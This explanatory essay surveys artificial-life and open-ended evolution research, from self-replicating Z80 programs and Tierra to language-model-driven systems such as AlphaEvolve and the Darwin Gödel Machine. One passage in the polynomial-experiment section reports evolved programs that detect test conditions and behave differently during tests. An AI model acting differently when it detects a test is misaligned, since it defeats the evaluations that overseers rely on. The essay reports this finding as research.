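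Length is probably much of the reason. In the version of BFF that Knierim and colleagues used, about one random program in 29 million is a replicator. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random attempts. That figure overstates the difficulty, because other strings would presumably work too and the 25 bytes need not all appear at once. Even so, no plausible amount of computing could make up a difference that large by luck alone. A language needs to make short replicators possible and to run random code without failing. Randazzo and Versari told The Cognitive Revolution that they wanted programs to run as permissively as possible, because in a stricter language such as C++ random code would fail every time.

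### Replicators that also solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether programs that arose from random bytes could evolve to compute something useful as well as copy themselves. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids, and gave each grid a polynomial to evaluate, such as 2n or n² + n.

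In each epoch, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The simulator then tested each program on three inputs. Programs that failed had a 30 per cent chance of interacting with a partner, while those that passed had a 100 per cent chance, less a penalty for the time they took. The partner was usually a neighbour, but one time in 20 it could come from any grid. The simulator joined the two programs, ran them and separated them, much as in the earlier experiments.

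No outside routine copied programs. Solving its polynomial gave a program more chances to run, but if it couldn't copy itself, replicators eventually overwrote it. Replicators that solved their polynomials got more chances to copy themselves. Over a million epochs, both abilities evolved in the same programs.

At first, replication and arithmetic interfered with each other. The earliest successful replicators were chains of "load" and "push" instructions, which picked up two bytes at a time and wrote them into the partner. These chains had no loop and filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell.

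Replicators built around LDIR, the Z80's instruction for copying a block of memory, then replaced them. One such replicator needs only four bytes, two for the copy's destination and two for LDIR itself. The other 28 bytes are free for solving the polynomial, and the number of solved polynomials recovered and grew. The short replicator also withstands copying errors better. A change to one random byte misses all four of its copying bytes seven times in eight, whereas a load-and-push chain uses every byte for copying.

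The polynomial test sped up this replacement but did not cause it, because LDIR also replaced the chains when Cicala and colleagues removed the test. When they disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, programs evolved a longer loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. The test made more difference in that case. Without it, the new loop had still not fully replaced the chains after ten million epochs.

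The time penalty also led programs in a minority of runs to evolve different behavior during tests. The simulator put the test input in one of the processor's registers, but set that register to zero before an interaction. These programs stopped early when the register held a test input and went on to copy themselves when it held zero.

When the grids were completely isolated, programs solved only linear polynomials such as 2n. Occasional exchange between grids let programs that had solved an easier polynomial spread to another grid and evolve a solution to a harder one.

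Self-replication made programs worse at solving polynomials, though, which gives an engineer with a fixed goal good reason to keep control of the copying. Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the simulator copied programs perfectly, so the programs needed no copying code. On average, this version solved quadratic polynomials in more than 96 per cent of runs, against roughly 50 to 60 per cent when programs had to copy themselves. It solved cubic polynomials in 21 to 31 per cent of runs, against 4 to 7 per cent with self-copying. Self-replicating programs reached a given solution by more varied routes, but that variety did not make them better at the task.

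### What people still supplied

Nobody wrote the first replicator in these experiments. In the BFF runs without background mutation, the programs also produced all the variation after the start, and nobody chose which programs spread, so the selection was natural.

Selection in Cicala and colleagues' study was partly natural and partly artificial. LDIR replaced load-and-push chains with or without the arithmetic test, so that change was natural selection. But the experimenters chose the polynomials and how much a correct answer raised the chance of interaction, so the pressure to do arithmetic came from them. This is less direct than a genetic algorithm, which copies the winners itself, but the experimenters still chose which trait to favor, as breeders do.

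People also wrote the language, which matters a great deal in the Z80 because a single instruction, LDIR, does nearly all the copying. LDIR exists because programmers often need to copy blocks of memory. But Zilog's engineers designed the Z80 in the 1970s for ordinary computers, not to produce artificial life.

The pairing rule, which is easier to overlook, runs every program whether or not it does anything, gives it free access to another program's memory, and cuts the result into two pieces of the right length. A replicator therefore never has to find a host, get permission to write to it or arrange for its offspring to run. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tapes Together Strong* that many real systems restrict access to another program's memory.

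Jha and colleagues added one more natural-looking constraint, a limited supply of energy. Each of their 16,384 random Z80 programs received 24 units per epoch and used one for every instruction it ran. A new instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, with a fifth of it lost in the transfer. Replicators arose again, and stealing stayed rare, apparently because it drained the energy that both programs needed to run. Jha and colleagues write that "Nothing in our substrate is designed by hand". That is true of the programs, but the experimenters set the energy supply and how much each instruction used, and they invented the instruction for stealing.

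People also did all the upkeep. Energy inside the simulation was only a number, and no program did anything to obtain real electricity.

### Did complexity keep growing?

The programs grew more complex for a while after replicators appeared. In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes BFF programs that came to fill most of their 64 bytes with instructions, with loops inside loops and sometimes several replicators in one program. The number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands, although a simple replicator needs only a couple of hundred. Some of the extra replicators helped their host withstand mutation.

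This is the best case for continued growth, and it is fairly weak. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the evidence for later complexity anecdotal. A program that copies itself several times in one interaction performs more operations without necessarily doing anything new. High-order entropy doesn't show whether complexity keeps growing, because it measures structure, and a soup full of one unchanging replicator can score highly. According to the Nautilus essay, the winning replicator also keeps parts of its original design indefinitely.

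The environment affects how complex programs become. In Jha and colleagues' world, programs that interacted only with their neighbours became more complex, by the same entropy measure, than programs paired at random. When some places received much more energy than others, the randomly mixed populations stayed simple.

Growth is easier to see in the polynomial experiments because the programs have a problem to solve. When Cicala and colleagues expanded the list to 64 polynomials and included harder ones, a program evolved that computed n⁶ + n² + n. It fitted both this calculation and its own copying code into 32 bytes by using Horner's method, which multiplies in stages and reuses a running total. People had supplied the harder problem, though, and Cicala and colleagues say that the fixed program length limits how complex a solution can become.

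Self-replication and novelty may not go together. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compared 262,144 cellular automaton rules and found almost no correlation (−0.002) between whether a rule supported self-replication and how open-ended its behaviour looked, as scored from images by an AI model. Visual novelty is a poor measure of new adaptations, so this result doesn't show that replicators fail to innovate.

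## Has evolution inside a computer ever been open-ended?

A few simulated worlds have passed a formal test for open-ended evolution, but none has gone on producing new kinds of organism as life on Earth has. Most improve for a while and then stall. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, still named the failure to reproduce open-endedness artificially as one of two basic problems in the field. The other was that researchers had only one natural example, genetic evolution, to learn from. (They propose human culture as another.)

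How much a pass is worth depends on what "open-ended" means, and researchers have several answers.

### What counts as open-ended

At a workshop in York in 2015, researchers tried to list the signs of open-ended evolution separately from its possible causes. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, report that they settled on several kinds of open-endedness, each with its own observable hallmark:

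- New adaptations keep appearing.
- New kinds of entity keep appearing.
- Major transitions keep happening, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. Single cells becoming animals is an example.
- The ability to evolve keeps evolving.
- The most complex organisms keep getting more complex.
- Interactions between organisms keep getting more complex, as when a food web grows.

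Tierra's first parasite was both a new adaptation and a new kind of interaction, but a system has to keep producing such things to be open-ended.

The first hallmark is also too easy to satisfy alone. Alastair Channon, one of the workshop's speakers, gave the example of strings of bits that can grow longer, where selection favours longer strings. Each longer string is a new adaptation, and a longer one can always follow. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish new adaptations within a known range of possibilities from those outside any range fixed in advance. Many of the systems discussed at York had shown only the first kind.

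### Measuring adaptive activity

The best-known test comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. The idea is that a useful innovation lasts. An experimenter first chooses what to track, such as genotypes, and attaches a counter to each one. In the simplest version, the counter aᵢ(t) is just the age of genotype i at time t. Three statistics follow:

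- **Diversity**, D(t), is the number of genotypes that exist at time t.
- **Mean activity** is their average age, (1/D) Σ aᵢ.
- **New activity** is (1/D) Σ aᵢ, but summed only over genotypes whose ages fall in a narrow window. The window marks the point at which a genotype has lasted long enough to suggest that it is well adapted.

Some genotypes last through luck, so the experimenter also runs a neutral "shadow" of the world with the same mutation rate. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, and whenever one dies, a random member of the shadow population dies too. Genotypes in the shadow can last only through luck, so the experimenter compares the ages in the two runs to decide where to put the window, and also subtracts the shadow's activity from the real run's.

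Suppose a run has five genotypes at step 100, aged 2, 3, 12, 40 and 63 steps. Their ages total 120, so mean activity is 24. The shadow has eight genotypes, aged 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, with a mean of 4. Subtracting the shadow's mean leaves 20. If the window runs from 10 to 14 steps, only the 12-step-old genotype falls inside it, so new activity is 12/5, or 2.4. The shadow has no genotype in the window, so there is nothing to subtract.

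The run could continue in different ways:

| | Ages of the genotypes | Diversity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 2, 3, 12, 40, 63 | 5 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Step 200, if nothing new arises | 102, 103, 112, 140, 163 | 5 | 124 | 0 |
| Step 200, if new genotypes replace old ones | 2, 3, 12, 40, 63 | 5 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Step 200, if genotypes accumulate | Two of each age above | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |

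(Mean activity is shown before subtracting the shadow's.)

Mean activity in the frozen population rises by one every step, although evolution has stopped. Bedau and colleagues saw this rise when they turned mutation off. The shadow aged in the same way, so subtracting its activity cancelled the rise.

They sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
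|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every shadow run, and Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a simulated world by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the amount of resources agents had to use up to stay alive. Some runs lasted five million time steps, but diversity always levelled off.

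For the fossil record, they used two data sets, one of 7,111 families of organisms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Both showed diversity growing since the Cambrian period. The comparison with Echo isn't quite even. Nobody can run a shadow of the Earth, so they assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They also acknowledge that recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth.

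### How a trivial world can pass

Within a year, Maley had built simple simulated worlds that passed the test (*Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*). Each world was a grid of 256 by 256 squares, and each organism was a string of 32 bits.

In one of these worlds, parasites spread across a grid of hosts that never changed. A parasite did better the more of its bits matched its host's. Diversity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, so this world passed the test. The result was a little doubtful because new activity was still below the shadow's when the runs ended, though it was rising while the shadow's fell. Maley then let the hosts evolve to avoid matching the parasites. This time new activity was above the shadow's, and the statistics had the same pattern as the fossil record's.

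Maley didn't think anyone would accept such worlds as open-ended. The grid supplied the places to live, and nothing that evolved could surprise an observer, since a parasite could do no better than match 32 bits.

The pass also depended on when the runs stopped. A grid of 65,536 squares can't hold more than 65,536 kinds of organism, so its diversity is bounded in the long run. Maley ended each run when half the grid was full. The defence is that life on Earth is probably still in its growth phase too, with most of the sunlight that reaches it going unused. That seems reasonable, but it changes the test, because Bedau and colleagues defined "unbounded" by what happens as time goes to infinity.

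A world can also fail the test while it is adapting. In another of Maley's models, organisms won space by being different from their neighbours. This advantage disappeared as soon as others copied it, so successful genotypes didn't last, and new activity sank towards zero. An arms race with rapid turnover could fail for the same reason. Maley suggested looking for genotypes that spread unusually fast, not only those that survive unusually long.

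The definition of "unbounded" that Bedau and colleagues apply to diversity is a problem in biology as well. It requires the record value of a statistic to grow at least in proportion to time. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, the bacteria's fitness keeps rising, but the gains get smaller over time. Fitness would therefore count as bounded under this definition, even though, according to Taylor and colleagues, the data are best fit by a power law with no upper limit.

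### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

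- **Novelty:** whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later item that is harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history makes any given future item easier to predict. For t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Each frame is different, but once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, there is nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the output isn't learnable.

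This definition correctly excludes Channon's growing strings, because an observer who tracks their length soon expects longer strings and no longer finds them novel. It should also exclude a stalled run of Tierra. The run still produces new sequences of instructions, but if none of them affects reproduction, an observer interested in what programs do has nothing new to predict.

The result depends, though, on the observer and what the observer is trying to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for people. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and players who studied its games improved. Yet AlphaGo produced only ways to play Go, so it hardly shows the York workshop's harder hallmarks, such as new kinds of entity.

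The definition lets a system count as open-ended for a limited time, which is more informative than a plain yes or no. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period.

### How far the simulations got

Each run of Tierra eventually produced only neutral new variants. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor sorts Tierra's earlier innovations into two groups, tighter code and new ways to use other programs, and finds that even these have a "more-of-the-same" character. Maley suggests that innovation stopped early because, after the first parasites, most new programs replaced older ones without opening up any unused resource, so diversity didn't expand.

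In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues found that diversity was bounded in Evita, a close relative of Tierra. Taylor found much the same in Cosmos, a more elaborate descendant of Tierra.

In the 1990s Ray tried to get past the slowdown by giving Tierra a bigger and less uniform world. He rebuilt it to run across a network of computers, where the spare processor time on each machine varied with what its owner was doing. Programs could check conditions on other machines and move there. Ray also started with a more complicated ancestor, which ran several threads of code in parallel, some specialised for sensing other machines and some for reproducing. He hoped that evolution would add further specialised types. The division of labour survived evolution, even though simpler programs could have displaced it, but the number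 of types didn't grow.

Geb, Channon's simulated world of agents controlled by evolving neural networks, has the best claim to have passed a test for open-ended evolution. It scored as unbounded on the activity statistics and on a stricter version that Channon developed. The agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Channon later reported that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals kept increasing as the limits on the world were raised.

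It is less clear what this activity produced. Channon told the York workshop that the behaviours became harder to see as evolution went on. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) write in *Open-endedness* that anyone watching could see creatures learn to chase each other but not much beyond that, and that all such worlds remained far from nature. Observers may have missed some adaptations, since an adaptation inside a neural network could be real without being visible. But if nobody can say what the new adaptations are, a good score on the statistics is weak evidence of continuing invention.

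In early tests of Avida's default world, fitness rose with no sign of a limit. But people chose which tasks earned programs rewards, as in the EQU experiment, and fitness can rise without new kinds of organism evolving.

More recent experiments have run for longer, with broadly similar results. In the polynomial experiments of 2026, some of which lasted ten million epochs, people still had to supply the harder problems.

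### Why evolution stalls

The simplest explanation is that the runs have been too small and too short. Some people at York thought researchers should assume, until they found a reason not to, that any system would be open-ended given more time and space. Taylor reported in 2014 that most worlds held only a few hundred organisms, or a few thousand at most, and that Avida's largest populations had about 12,000. For comparison, surveys of wild species put the typical minimum for long-term survival at about 5,000 individuals. A world with predators needs many more prey than predators, so a few thousand organisms are too few to form much of a food web.

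Lenski's bacteria partly support this explanation. They have kept adapting in flasks, a fairly simple environment, and some even came to specialise in feeding on what others excrete. But a flask holds hundreds of millions of cells, and each cell has a far richer chemistry than any digital organism, so the experiment can't separate the effect of population size from that of chemistry.

David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability suggests a better test. If a system hits a ceiling, the experimenter increases its memory or population, checks whether the ceiling rises, and repeats. Geb did well on a test of this sort. Nobody can run the test forever, so it can only show that the ceiling has kept rising so far. The choice of statistic also matters, because a larger grid would let Maley's parasites become more diverse without becoming more interesting.

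More computing power can't produce endless major transitions either. Each transition combines many individuals into fewer, larger ones. Ackley argued that in a finite world, the process would end with a single individual that lives for ever.

Another explanation is that the worlds are too simple for complexity to be an advantage. In most, the environment is a passive space that holds the organisms and perhaps some food. Taylor contrasts this with Karl Sims's simulation of three-dimensional physics, in which Sims evolved creatures with jointed bodies. Their lifelike movements came as much from the physics as from their evolved controllers. When Sims made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, they evolved a wide range of bodies and tactics, because a body can block, push or grab in ways that nobody had to specify in advance.

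Other systems stopped when they ran out of tasks. POET evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, and moves agents between courses so that skills learned on one can help on another. The resulting agents could cross terrain that agents trained directly on it could not. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once an agent can cross every course its terrain settings can describe. AdA's case is less clear-cut. Its performance improved both with more tasks and with a larger agent, so the environment and the agent may need to grow together.

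But adding detail to a world doesn't guarantee more interesting evolution. Steen Rasmussen works on protocells, which are minimal chemical systems meant to reproduce themselves. In simulations, Rasmussen's design could evolve only a faster metabolism, but a richer environment gave it more room to evolve. Rasmussen also warned that adding complexity carelessly tends to produce "black tar" instead of anything interesting. Nobody has a reliable rule for where to add it.

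A fixed encoding could stop evolution even in a rich world. In von Neumann's design, the tape describes the copier, the constructor and the controller, so all of them can change. Taylor applied the same scheme to Tierra and found that a program encodes only the copier and any extras. The simulator does the work of the constructor and the controller by interpreting each instruction and determining which comes next. Mutations can therefore rewrite a Tierran program without changing what any instruction means.

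The same problem limits what organisms can sense and do. Echo's agents can evolve when to fight or trade, but they can't evolve a new kind of action, because the simulator interprets their genes as settings for a fixed list of actions. In most worlds, organisms can evolve more complicated ways to process their inputs but can't evolve a new sense organ. Taylor thinks new ways of sensing and acting distinguish creative evolution from evolution that only produces more of the same.

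Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that variation, heredity and selection aren't enough for open-ended evolution because they don't allow for a change in what counts as an individual. Turney adds fusion (separate individuals become parts of a new one), fission (the reverse), and some mechanism that makes the parts cooperate. Mitochondria, for example, were once free-living cells, and many of their genes have since moved into the host's genome, which keeps the mitochondria tied to the host. Turney checked the conditions against fifteen transitions in biology and human culture, including the origin of language, and found that they could account for all of them. The check covers only past transitions, so it doesn't show that a program built to these conditions would keep evolving.

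The last explanation is that digital organisms can't alter their surroundings enough to create new ways of living. Trees created a way of living for climbing animals, and beavers' dams change the conditions for many other species. In Maley's toy worlds, by contrast, every place to live was there from the start.

In 2014, Soros and Stanley published four conditions for open-ended evolution, including one of this kind. As Hughes and colleagues summarise them, an organism must meet some minimal criterion before it can reproduce, new organisms must create new opportunities to meet that criterion, organisms must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the encoding must not limit how complex organisms can become.

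To test the four conditions, Soros and Stanley made a world called Chromaria. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and a creature can reproduce only if it finds a place to settle where the colours match its own well enough. It then stays there and becomes part of the scenery, so its body gives later creatures new colours to match. Evolution was less inventive in versions of Chromaria that broke one of the conditions. This is better evidence than most of the explanations have, because the experimenters changed one thing and watched what happened. But it comes from a single world built around the conditions, and a condition that matters there might not be necessary elsewhere. The full version doesn't show that the four conditions are sufficient either, since matching colours is a narrow challenge.

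These explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test separately. Networked Tierra had more computing power and a more varied environment than the original, but the simulator still fixed the meaning of every instruction. Its failure to produce new types of thread suggests that modest increases in size and variety aren't enough, but is little evidence of what would happen in a very large network. The argument that fixed encodings make evolution stall is persuasive, but it rests mainly on the design of systems that stalled. A stronger test would be to let the encoding change in one of those systems, keep everything else the same, and see whether evolution started again.

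### Leaving out the fitness function

Tierra's slowdown is direct evidence that removing the fitness function isn't enough to make evolution open-ended. Echo's diversity levelled off too, although an agent's success there depended on the other agents and not on a score. Many researchers have thought that removing the fitness function was the main requirement, and Ray made this kind of argument for self-reproducing programs.

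Thomas Miconi, who built three-dimensional worlds without explicit fitness functions, also objected that even where organisms reproduce themselves, the programmer has to design some part of reproduction in advance. In Tierra, for example, Ray wrote the rules for dividing and dying. Such rules remain when the explicit fitness function is removed, and each one limits which ways of reproducing can succeed.

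Taylor replies that how much a designer has to fix depends on how the world separates organisms from their environment. If a program's processor is an object that only the simulator can create, evolution can't change it. If organisms had to build everything they use from the same materials as their surroundings, the designer would have to fix much less. The designer would still have to choose the basic laws, but that would limit evolution less than choosing how organisms reproduce.

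Starting with organisms that do all their own copying may even be unwise. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor suggests that a good first replicator would leave copying to its surroundings, much as early RNA may have done. A mutation then couldn't destroy its ability to be copied, and selection could act on whatever else it did, such as speeding up a useful reaction. Better copying machinery could evolve later. If this is right, a replicator's most important property is how much it can do besides copy itself, which is close to Barricelli's complaint about plain numbers.

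A fitness function doesn't rule out variety, either. Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Stanley, scores each candidate by how differently it behaves from earlier ones and copies the most unusual. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that couldn't walk, it produced better walkers on average than a search that rewarded walking. But somebody has to define what counts as different behaviour, and Stanley and colleagues say even algorithms aimed at variety soon exhaust the spaces they search.

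### What the physical world could add

The physical world is an attractive remedy because it doesn't have most of these limits. A simulated object has only the properties that somebody programmed, so organisms can't evolve eyes in a simulation without light. A real object has weight, temperature, stiffness, colour and electrical resistance whether or not anyone thought they would matter, and organisms can evolve to sense or depend on any of them.

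Physical organisms are also made of the same stuff as their surroundings. A cell's genes encode the machinery that reads them, so that machinery can evolve too, and nothing outside the cell sets the organism's boundary. One organism's body or waste can be another's home or food without anyone writing a rule to allow it. In a related proposal, Ackley suggested defining a software world's physics and chemistry and letting organisms emerge, instead of defining the organisms.

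This kind of richness isn't enough for evolution. A rock has many physical properties but doesn't evolve, and a physical machine still needs a way to produce offspring that inherit what makes it different from other machines. Building those offspring takes materials and time that copying a file does not.

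## What changes when a program does the selecting?

When a program does the selecting, people no longer have to act in each cycle, but in the systems built so far they still decide what counts as success. This was already true of genetic algorithms. The newer change is that a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code) produces the variation by reading a program and proposing an edit. An automatic test then determines whether the edited version is likely to have descendants.

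A language model's edits often leave ordinary code working, which gets around the brittleness that led Ray to invent a new machine language. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) sent the prompts behind 36 improvements to a language model ten more times each. For at least half of the prompts, all ten new programs ran. Each prompt had already produced an improvement, so programs from typical prompts probably run less often.

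### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs for tasks that a computer can score. Before a run, a person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is the fitness function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

1. The system takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
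2. Language models write modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The system adds the best working ones to the database, where they can become parents. To preserve variety, it can keep separate populations or save the best program of each type.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. One example is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. AlphaEvolve could evolve programs that draw such a network directly, but it usually evolved programs that search for one. Each program might get 100 seconds to search, and its score is that of the best network it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of networks. Each program also tries to improve on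 the best network found so far, so programs that search broadly may do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments may do well later.

Some of the results are in practical use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolved scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The AlphaEvolve system also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it 20 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips.

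Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one fairly simple problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model, but the small model couldn't find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Mixing in weaker models sometimes worked better than using only the strongest ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. AlphaEvolve's developers tested versions with parts removed and found that the evolutionary loop, the detailed prompts and the stronger models all contributed to its results. Outside groups have since built similar systems. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

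### How much of the gain comes from evolution

A rising score doesn't show that a system is inventing anything. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that about 30 per cent of the lines added to programs were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

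They then took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimiser, allowing only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the final result of the full evolutionary run, so ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the late progress in those runs. The runs did not include AlphaEvolve itself and lasted only 100 steps each, and longer runs might do better.

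The winning programs were also typically only four to six edits from the starting program. When the researchers resent the prompts that had produced the 36 improvements, the new programs almost never matched the originals but typically recovered about three quarters of the score. This suggests that much of the gain came from the language model's training combined with the material in the prompt. Long series of accumulated changes, like the 111 steps that led to EQU in Avida, seem to matter less here.

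### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the programs that evolve also do the editing, unlike those in AlphaEvolve. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they are beneficial.

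It evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus ordinary code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it evolves. One cycle works like this:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
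4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule in the first step gives each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them has a weight of only 0.047. But once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be picked.

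Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared the full system with versions that lacked one part:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 40% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

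(These scores are for subsets of the benchmarks. On all of Polyglot, the full system improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.)

The archive made the largest difference. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, much like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Self-improvement made a smaller difference. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so letting agents improve their own editing accounts for at most 11 points of the full run's 30-point gain. The full run also cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the last two versions in the table cost about $10,000 each, so some of its advantage may come from using more computing.

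The improvements included a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Some of the improvements also helped with other models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent and the starting agent 19 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than its starting version with either of two other models.

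The process that Zhang and colleagues call open-ended has an endpoint, because an agent that solves every task gets a perfect score, and the parent rule excludes agents with perfect scores. The researchers suggest letting the tasks evolve too.

### Agents that change how they improve

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest successor so far to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original, agents couldn't change the step that turned test results into a suggested improvement. That step suited programming but not other work. The new system puts it inside the agent's own code, so an agent can change how it rewrites itself.

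The system was tested on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. Its score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot. The starting agent scored zero on the papers because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of that gain came simply from fixing the format. A version of the original system that people had adapted by hand for each task scored 0.59 and 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant, but matching that version without the hand-adaptation is still an achievement.

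A transfer test gives better evidence that the ability to improve itself evolved. The researchers used agents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to develop a grader for Olympiad mathematics. In 50 attempts, the starting agent typically made no progress, while the evolved agents made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that makes changes, not the part that does the task.

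People still fixed the tasks, the tests and the language model, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the field as a whole and identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint. Other successors change the rules of selection. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants do (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

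### Opponents as a moving target

A fixed test eventually runs out of things to reward, but opponents might keep providing new challenges. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game whose language, Redcode, Ray thought too brittle for evolution. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each has to keep running while making the others run an instruction that stops them.

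The method starts with one warrior, evolves a second to beat it, then evolves a third to beat both, and so on. Within each round, the language model rewrites warriors, and the system keeps the best warrior of each type, defined by memory use and number of threads. Points are spread evenly over the length of a battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment share them equally. In a two-warrior battle worth two points, a warrior that dies halfway through gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

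Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only 28 per cent on average, because each had specialised in its own opponent. They then evolved warriors over successive rounds against a growing list of opponents, and these became better at fighting human-written programs they had not faced before. One of the strongest could beat or tie about 85 per cent of them.

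Across 96 runs, however, warriors' behaviour changed less with each round. It also became more similar from run to run, though their code did not. Some of this slowdown follows from the design, because each new champion matters less as the list of opponents gets longer. A short list would keep behaviour changing, but much of that change is circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Including ten earlier champions in the list instead of one reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent.

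Opponents on the list also never change, whereas Tierra's hosts and parasites could respond to each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once, which would be closer to Tierra. The way programs reproduce differs from Tierra too. Some warriors copy themselves around memory, which helps them survive a battle, but an outside program decides which warriors have descendants.

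### A model as the judge of what is interesting

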